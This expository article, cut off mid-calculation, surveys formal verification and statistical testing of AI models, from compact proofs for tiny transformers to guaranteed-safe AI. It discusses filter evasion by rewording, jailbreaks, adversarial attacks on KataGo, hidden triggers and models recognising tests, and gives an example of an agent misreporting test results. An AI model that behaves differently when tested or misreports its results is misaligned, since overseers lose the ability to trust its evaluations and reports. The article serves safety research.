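Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether this understanding leads to shorter proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has about 8,300 parameters and a single attention head, the component that determines how much each position in the input contributes to the result. They aimed to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

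All the models had learned much the same method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then copies whatever it attends to. So 60 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as 50.

Most of the inputs are redundant because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the model's output more than the worst of them could alone. To show that the model answers 60 for the input 5, 60, 12, 30, the proof only has to check simpler inputs that keep the 60 and the final 30 and use at most one of the other two numbers. The final number has to be treated separately because the model produces its answer at that position. The proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, but it proves a slightly lower accuracy because it counts an input as wrong whenever one of its simpler versions fails.

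| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding effects | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ by one technique. When two effects depend on the same number, a proof that bounds them separately has to assume the worst value of that number for each effect, even if the two worst values differ. Gross and colleagues moved the average of one effect into the other before bounding them, which removed much of the resulting looseness and doubled the accuracy they could prove.

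The second proof's advantage grows quickly with the length of the input. Testing every input of 20 numbers would take $2^{120}$ runs, while the number of steps in the second proof grows only with the square of the length. By the same formula, the proof for an equally simple model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and prompts of 1,000 tokens would take roughly $10^{21}$ steps, far less computing than it takes to train a large language model. But real models have dozens of layers, and nobody can explain them nearly as well as this simple one.

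A mistaken explanation produces a weak limit or a long proof, but never a false limit, because the calculation gives a valid limit for any weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have reached by other means.

### Where the unexplained parts break the proof

Even in these tiny models, the explanation leaves out many small effects that look like noise. A proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. One of their proofs guaranteed the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

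Extra layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the approach to a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Instead of an explanation written by hand, it uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity in every layer as a combination of a few features. If the description of layer $l-1$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error in the next layer satisfies

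$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input and $\tau_l$ is the new error the layer adds. Suppose every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01. After 12 layers the limit is about 41, and after 48 layers it is nearly three trillion. The real error may stay tiny throughout, but the proof can't show it.

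The limits for the story-writing model were informative within a single layer but useless for the whole model. Part of $\tau_l$ comes from several features acting on the same unit at once. The researchers penalised this when training the crosscoder, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This reduces one source of error, but the multiplication by $K_l$ remains. The paper also cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that, in networks that learned algebraic operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter limit for the same length of proof.

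Another response is to stop requiring a worst-case guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that the unexplained parts behave like typical noise. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, describes a search for mathematical explanations that could show whether a network will behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. An argument that relies on typical behaviour can be good evidence, but it isn't a proof, because the unexplained parts might happen to reinforce one another.

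### The largest transformers

Size alone does not rule out a proof. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks with billions of parameters, designed so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. That limit gives a robustness guarantee without a search through on-off patterns. But the design leaves out attention, which language models depend on and for which such a limit is hard to obtain.

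In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied robustness analysis to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 124 million parameters, and they knew of no earlier analysis from input to output for a transformer that large. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. The team let all these numbers change by up to 0.002 and asked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. In 45 of 50 cases, they could show that it stayed more likely than the 19 next most likely tokens. They could show this for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in only 20 cases.

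For a version with 355 million parameters, the analysis covered only the second layer's attention, on inputs of eight tokens. A head's main target provably stayed the same in 41 per cent of cases. A search for counterexamples found none in 91 per cent, so the true share probably lies between the two figures. Each input took about 45 minutes.

These results are not quite proofs, because beyond the first layer the method uses an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. The team found no counterexamples in 450 checks, which is encouraging, but the guarantee still depends on sampling.

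The more serious limitation is that the result covers only one actual prompt per region. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of this size are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the infinitely many other lists of numbers in the region do not correspond to any text.

Larger regions would often contain real changes in behaviour, and no verifier can prove that a model is stable across a region where its behaviour changes. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in each prompt with a dictionary synonym, and GPT-2 predicted a different next token 21 per cent of the time. It also isn't clear that a model should be stable in this sense, since a different next token can begin an equally good answer.

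### Banned strings and forbidden tools

Suppose a company wants its model never to output a certain password. This requirement is easy to state formally: for every prompt and every random choice the software makes, the output does not contain the password. For the model alone, this is usually false, because the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary, any string of tokens can appear, however unlikely.

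A filter can make the statement true by reading the output one character at a time, tracking how much of the password the latest characters match, and holding those characters back until the match fails or is complete. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They show that an exact filter exists for any finite list of banned phrases, and that its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the output. Engineers could prove such a filter correct with the methods they use for other software, and the proof would cover outputs of any length from any model.

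The guarantee covers only the strings on the list. A model could still write the password backwards, put a space between the letters or translate it into a code that the user suggested. The company can ban the variants it thinks of, but its aim is that nobody learns the password, which depends on what readers can work out from the text.

A rule against calling a forbidden tool is more useful, because the tool call is the event to be prevented and not just a sign of it. A gate, a software check that enforces authorisation rules for agents, can enforce this rule without any analysis of the model. According to Amer and colleagues, exact enforcement requires that somebody list the forbidden actions and that the gate detect every action and be able to stop it.

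Like a kernel, the gate doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. This doesn't help when every action is permitted but the content is harmful, as can happen when an agent sends an email or writes a file. The gate then has to check the text before allowing the action.

### Dangerous help

A specification of dangerous help would have to classify outputs as allowed or forbidden, but the text alone often doesn't contain enough information to do so. For example, "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because it produces a toxic gas" is a safety warning that also tells the reader how to produce a toxic gas. Similarly, a nurse and a poisoner both need to know which dose of a drug is lethal.

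The missing information includes who the reader is and what they already know. It may also include other conversations, since someone can assemble a dangerous procedure from several answers that are harmless on their own, possibly from different models. It also includes scientific facts, some still undiscovered, so a description of a chemical reaction that seems harmless given what chemists know today might turn out to be dangerous next year. Stating the property formally would require a world model that covers readers as well as chemistry.

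An exact filter still exists for outputs up to a given length, as Amer and colleagues point out. There are only finitely many such outputs, so once somebody has decided which to forbid, a very long list could settle every case. But no method can produce these lists for every length when the underlying policy is undecidable. Amer and colleagues also prove that no filter can be exact if outputs have no length limit and the reader carries out any instructions as faithfully as a computer with unlimited time. They note that real people are not like this, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary readers, and the lack of a definition is the more immediate problem.

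A company can define "dangerous" output as whatever a classifier flags, where the classifier is another network trained on examples that people have labelled. This makes the rule precise, and a filter can enforce it perfectly by running the classifier on every output and withholding those it flags. The guarantee is exhaustive, but it covers only the outputs the classifier flags, which may not match those that are actually dangerous. A user who finds a wording the classifier misses can get past the filter even though it is working exactly as specified.

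Verifying the classifier helps only a little. Ladner and colleagues report that one of the two small networks in the safeNLP set handles medical questions, and that the set's designers suggest verified networks like these could screen inputs for larger models. But the proofs cover only boxes of numbers around sentences already collected.

A company could also set its filter to block anything doubtful. Amer and colleagues argue that this extra caution has a downside, because a blocked answer may have contained a warning or a remedy. They recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, the expected pattern of use and the kind of attacker. Nobody can prove that a system follows such a rule by inspecting outputs one at a time, but testers would know what to measure.

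### Deception

Deceiving someone means, roughly, saying something you believe is false so that they will believe it. Each part of this definition is hard to verify. "The pharmacy is open" may be true on Monday and false on Sunday, so a filter that blocks false statements would need current facts about the world. Even when the facts never change, an exact test for truth may not exist. Amer and colleagues show that no filter can pass every true statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers and block every false one, though an algorithm can do this if the statements involve only addition.

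But even a perfect test for truth wouldn't detect deception. The same false sentence could be an error a model learned from its training data, or a lie told by a model whose internal state represents the claim as false. A filter that sees only the text can't distinguish the two. True statements can also deceive, as when an agent reports "98 tests passed" and leaves out the two that failed.

A specification would therefore have to refer to the inside of the model. A first attempt might require that the model never assert a claim it represents as false. To check this, a verifier needs definitions of "assert" and "represents as false" that are correct on every prompt in the range, including prompts unlike any that researchers have studied. Amer and colleagues make the related point that a lie detector's success on known examples does not show that it will recognise unanticipated forms of deception.

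Researchers often interpret a language model's internal state by training a simpler network to stand in for part of the model and examining which features are active in the stand-in. Ladner and Althoff show that these readings can be fragile. In one of their examples, the main features for a request about growing a pathogen culture related to pathogens, but after a small rewording that kept the meaning, the main features related to workplace culture. A safety auditor relying on those features would have refused the first request and allowed the second. If the features for "false" or "intends to mislead" changed this easily, a proof that used them would apply only to the stand-in, not to the model.

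Some narrow cases are much easier to verify. If an agent reports in a fixed form that a program passed its tests, ordinary software can compare the report with the test log or fill in the result itself. Engineers could verify that software completely. The guarantee would cover only that field of the report, and the agent could still mislead people in the text it writes below.

### How much could better tools change?

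The obstacles to finding structure look less permanent than the obstacles to writing specifications. Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 to make it easier to verify, which cut the proven limit on its error by about 90 per cent. The retrained version also used far fewer features at a time, about 14 on average. They tried to prove that a sentence's 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest when somebody swapped words for synonyms, but could do so for only two or three. They think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is not robust.

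They also propose verifying a model one block of layers at a time. For each block, a verifier would prove that every input inside one box produces an output inside another. If each output box fits inside the next block's input box, the results combine into a proof about the whole model, much as an invariant extends a proof from one step of a program to the next. The method doesn't work yet. For one layer of GPT-2, the boxes they could handle were about five times too small. Developers could retrain any block whose output box was too large, an option that people verifying somebody else's model don't have.

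*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) took the idea of building for verification furthest. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 whose components are easier to analyse, and removed the operations that rescale its internal numbers, which barely reduced how well it predicts text. Somani then used short symbolic programs to replace the attention heads needed for one task, choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a quotation. A verifier proved in 67 seconds that the resulting circuit, which has three connections, chooses correctly between the two marks on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small changes to the final internal state never alter that choice.

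Running the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the choices. The proof adds the guarantee about internal changes, and it applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. The success was hard to repeat on the nearly identical task of matching brackets, where no circuit was exact until it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale researchers have to build the object they want to verify.

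AI provers could make it practical to prove properties of much larger models. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for a model with one attention head, and nobody would do the same by hand for a model with thousands. An AI could propose explanations and turn them into proofs, and a checker would discard those that fail, even if a proof ran to many millions of lines. The definitions for such work are starting to appear. *TorchLean* (2026) describes neural networks in Lean, so that the network being run and the network in the proof share the same definition. Without a shared definition, the two versions could differ slightly in how they handle attention, and a correct proof might then not apply to the network being run.

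Proofs that took less work to produce would help most with models that have a simple internal structure, or that developers are willing to redesign to have one. They would help less against a developer who deliberately hid a behaviour in a model, since cryptographic theory shows that some hidden behaviours cannot be found by any feasible inspection. An AI could also draft a formal definition of dangerous help or deception, perhaps a better one than people have written so far, but people would still have to judge whether it matched what they meant.

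## How much assurance can testing give where proof is out of reach?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will never give dangerous help, but a developer can run the model on millions of prompts and count the failures. If there are none, the developer can calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails.

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ trials then succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so testers can rule out every $p$ that would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

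$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes all $n$ trials, its failure rate is below $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the rate were higher, a test of this length would have exposed a failure at least 95 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below $3/n$. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is $4.6/n$. If one trial fails, the limit at 95 per cent confidence rises to about $4.7/n$.

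A common requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour. To show this by testing, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to 342 years.

Language models are much quicker to test, but they also get much more use. Thirty million prompts without a failure put an upper bound of one in ten million on the failure rate. At a billion prompts a day, that still allows up to 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion prompts without a failure, as many as users send in three days.

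### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why it is reasonable to require a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

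Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and project the trend forwards. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

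Testing has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated what a clean record says about the future. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

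$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or a long record with similar products. For example, an engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially have that confidence before testing begins.

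*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does similar calculations for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

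These calculations ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. It is therefore more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The post finds that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

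### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers in the same areas would, at their usual rate, have been in about 1,024 crashes that injured somebody, including 58 that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured somebody (82 per cent fewer), including about 3 that caused serious injury or death (95 per cent fewer).

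Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, conducted a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. Small samples can be unreliable, however. The rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower overall but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

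Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The national death rate they used implies about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough for a comparison.

The figures also cover only ordinary streets, not freeways, in cities with little or no snow. They combine all versions of Waymo's software, and the company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

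On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had made changes after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Even if the cars' low crash rate on city streets is accurate, it provides almost no evidence about how they handle a closed freeway lane.

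### When the trials are not like the use

The $3/n$ bound requires independent trials. Suppose a tester makes 30 million prompts by filling in the blanks of 1,000 templates, and the model responds the same way to every version of a template. The test then contains only 1,000 independent trials, so the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 million.

The trials must also match the conditions in which the system is later used. If a model gets new tools or its users start asking about a new subject, it will receive some kinds of prompts that the testers never sampled.

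Even if the conditions stay the same, the bound covers only the average failure rate. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a trillion produces a dangerous answer. A test of thirty million random prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the claimed bound of one in ten million will still be correct. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can send it repeatedly and publish it for others to use.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

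KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, specifically to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

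An adversarial Go program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although human amateurs can easily beat the adversarial program. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring before KataGo recognises the danger. Human experts can learn to beat KataGo the same way.

Estimating KataGo's strength from games against ordinary opponents would have missed this weakness. By contrast, a weak solution of a game such as checkers guarantees that a program that follows it never loses, however strangely the opponent plays.

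Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. With further training, however, the adversary's win rate went from 0 back up to 92 per cent. The team also trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries, but new ones still beat it. The table gives results at different levels of search, measured by how many times KataGo explores possible continuations before each move:

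| KataGo version | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

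The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. But an opponent that plays badly should not win 42 per cent of its games against a superhuman program. The 91 per cent win rate came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find these variations no harder to defend against than the original, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next. Replacing its network with a transformer did not remove the weakness.

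Go should be one of the easier games in which to make an AI robust, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and AI already plays much better than people. A language model accepts any text, so an attacker can try far more inputs.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

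Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only the remaining tenth provides evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound rises from $3/n$ to $30/n$. Thirty million clean prompts would then limit failures to one in a million instead of one in ten million. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials gives any bound. Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations, but they also need to know how often the model still recognises them.

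### Randomised smoothing

Some methods combine a limited number of trials with a mathematical argument, which gives more assurance than the trials alone. Randomised smoothing does this for local robustness, even in networks much too large for ordinary verifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, run the network on all of them and return the most common label.

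Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives noisy copies the label "cat" with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then "cat" remains the most common label for every altered image within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p$. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the network can't give the two groups very different labels. This part is proved for any network.

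Only $p$ comes from sampling. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, with a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong. This is the same calculation as for the $3/n$ bound. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, $p$ is at least 0.99993 and $R$ is about $3.8\sigma$. Extending $R$ to $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. More noise also increases $R$, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

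On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues' best network was both correct and certified up to a distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an existing image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

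The permitted changes are still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.5 spread evenly across a photograph's 150,528 values shifts each one by about a third of a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The guarantee covers one image at a time, and it applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the original network.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

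A developer can learn more from a clean test than that the model passed. Two prompts may both produce safe answers even though one had a $10^{-16}$ chance of producing a dangerous answer and the other a $10^{-4}$ chance. The developer can sometimes calculate these chances from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for a dangerous answer to appear.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a dangerous answer its elicitation probability, and found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the number of prompts. Suppose the highest is $10^{-16}$ among 100 prompts, $10^{-8}$ among 1,000 and $10^{-4}$ among 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent, so a developer would expect about $10^{-2}$ among 100,000. Somebody who sends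 the worst of those 100,000 prompts a hundred times will probably get the dangerous answer, even though the original test would almost certainly have found none.

Jones and colleagues predicted behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. At that ratio, a developer could use a test of a million prompts to anticipate what happens in a billion. Such a forecast is an extrapolation, so it can fail if the trend changes or if people send kinds of prompts that the test didn't include.

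### Estimating very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define a related problem. Given a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, a model $M$ and a yes-or-no test $C$ for the unwanted behaviour, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

Plain sampling doesn't help when the probability of the unwanted behaviour is far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, because the estimate is almost always zero whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Wu and Hilton studied a simple version in which the unwanted behaviour is one particular token and the model always picks its highest-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

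One approach is importance sampling, which tests inputs that are more likely to cause the behaviour and then corrects the estimate for their overrepresentation. Suppose a model misbehaves only if three particular words appear in three particular places, and each appears there in one text in a thousand, independently of the others. The probability of misbehaviour is then $10^{-9}$. A tester who suspects these words can put each in its place half the time, independently, so that one text in eight triggers the behaviour. Texts with all three words in place are $500^3$, or 125 million, times as common in this sample as in ordinary use. Dividing one eighth by 125 million gives $10^{-9}$, and a few hundred texts are enough for a good estimate.

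Another approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare case. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small transformers, importance sampling worked better than extrapolation, and both worked better than plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by breaking a rare event into more common steps. Let $S$ be a score that measures how close the model is to the unwanted output. With rising thresholds $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_k$, where passing the last one means that the output occurs,

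$$p = \Pr(S \ge s_1)\,\Pr(S \ge s_2 \mid S \ge s_1) \cdots \Pr(S \ge s_k \mid S \ge s_{k-1}).$$

If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, the event has a probability of $10^{-9}$. A thousand samples per step add up to 9,000, while plain sampling would need billions. The tester also has to find inputs that have already passed one threshold, usually by slightly changing earlier ones. The paper also introduces a way to score competing methods, because an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste effort on a false alarm.

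All these methods rely on clues that lead towards the failure. If somebody has hidden a trigger behind a hash function, there may be no near misses to score and no suspicious words to include in test inputs. The estimate would then be close to zero, even though anyone who knows the trigger can cause the failure at will.

### Statistical certificates for language models

A statistical certificate gives a range for a model's failure rate, a confidence level, and the distribution of inputs it covers. The range comes from observed samples, whereas some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would compute probability bounds from a world model.

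*Lumos* (2025) reports such ranges for two small language models on ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's safety training). Qwen3-4B's probability of answering safely was between 79 and 100 per cent on its best prompts, and between 0 and 21 per cent on three others. The second result is more useful because it shows that the model is unsafe in those conditions, whereas the first still allows for one unsafe answer in five.

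A certificate can also give a lower limit on the probability of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower limit of zero, because harmful answers from a well-trained model are too rare to appear in the sample. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers and obtains a rigorous lower limit above zero. For example, if steering uncovers a harmful answer that the unsteered model would give with probability one in a million, the total probability of harm must be at least one in a million. Such a limit can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

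Developers often test many settings, such as different thresholds for a filter, and keep one that passes. This makes a lucky pass more likely. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a zero-failure bound that can correct for this:

$$u = 1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{L}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of samples, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate and $L$ is the number of bounds that must hold together, for example one for each setting. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is the familiar $3/m$ for one setting and about $7.6/m$ for 100. To certify a failure rate below 1 per cent, a developer needs at least 299 clean samples for a single setting and 757 for a choice among 100. Covering 100 settings therefore takes only about 2.5 times as many samples as covering one, but the bound holds only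 if the developer counts every setting they tried.

Someone also has to decide which answers count as failures. People can't read 30 million answers, so developers usually have another model judge them. Suppose the judge flags 90 per cent of harmful answers and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. If one answer in ten million is harmful, a test of 30 million prompts will produce about three harmful answers and 30,000 false alarms. People could read all the flagged answers, but they would still miss any harmful ones the judge didn't flag.

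*Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a method for certifying a model with an imperfect judge. If a judge flags a share $q$ of all answers, including a share $t$ of the harmful ones and $f$ of the harmless ones, the share that is really harmful is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

Developers have to estimate $t$ and $f$ from human-labelled answers. At $p = 10^{-7}$, an error of one in a million in $f$ is ten times the quantity they want to measure. The judge may also miss far more than 10 per cent of any kind of harm that is absent from the labelled answers. *Noisy but Valid* states that its certificates are relative to the labelled data and include any bias in the labels, and it warns against relying on them alone when the stakes are high.

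## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals assume can be verified?

Some researchers propose calculating the effects of an AI's actions instead of estimating them from samples. Someone would write down how the AI's surroundings behave and what must never happen there, and the AI could act only if a proof showed that its action was acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of proposals and gave it a common framework.

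### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The best evidence is a formal proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability of a violation, or even an estimate that would converge to a correct bound given enough computing time.

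They rank ways of building each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be safe simplifications of the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
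| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: none | 2: standard tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever; 8: a search that also reports how much it has left to cover | 10: a sound proof that people can read and check |

For strong guarantees, guaranteed-safe AI proposals call for a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level doesn't ensure that a result is useful. A rule about a network's inputs and outputs can be verified without a world model because it holds in any environment. However, as the ACAS Xu networks showed, satisfying such a rule may not keep two aircraft apart.

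The framework separates the world model from the AI because the model may be much simpler than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a strategy for playing it well. Someone who can write down the rules can check whether a move is legal without understanding how the player chose it. But few of the environments an AI operates in have a complete set of rules.

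### From a proposed action to a certificate

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) applies the framework to power grids. Operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they keep backup plants running even when renewable power is plentiful. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing. An AI might balance the grid more cheaply, but *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, reports that grid companies don't adopt learned controllers because these controllers lack safety guarantees.

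In Dalrymple's scheme, engineers and AI assistants first turn requirements such as "always maintain so many minutes of backup power" into equations. The AI must then prove that its proposed actions keep every quantity within its limits under all conditions the model allows.

For example, a small grid has solar panels, a gas plant and a battery that covers any shortfall. The specification is that the battery must always hold at least 20 megawatt-hours. According to the world model, demand stays between 50 and 60 megawatts, solar output stays between 10 and 25, and the gas plant delivers within 1 megawatt of its setting. The battery holds 40 megawatt-hours, and the AI proposes to run the gas plant at 35 megawatts for an hour.

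In the worst case, demand is 60, the panels supply 10 and the plant supplies 34, so the battery has to supply 16 megawatts. After $t$ hours it holds at least

$$40 - 16t,$$

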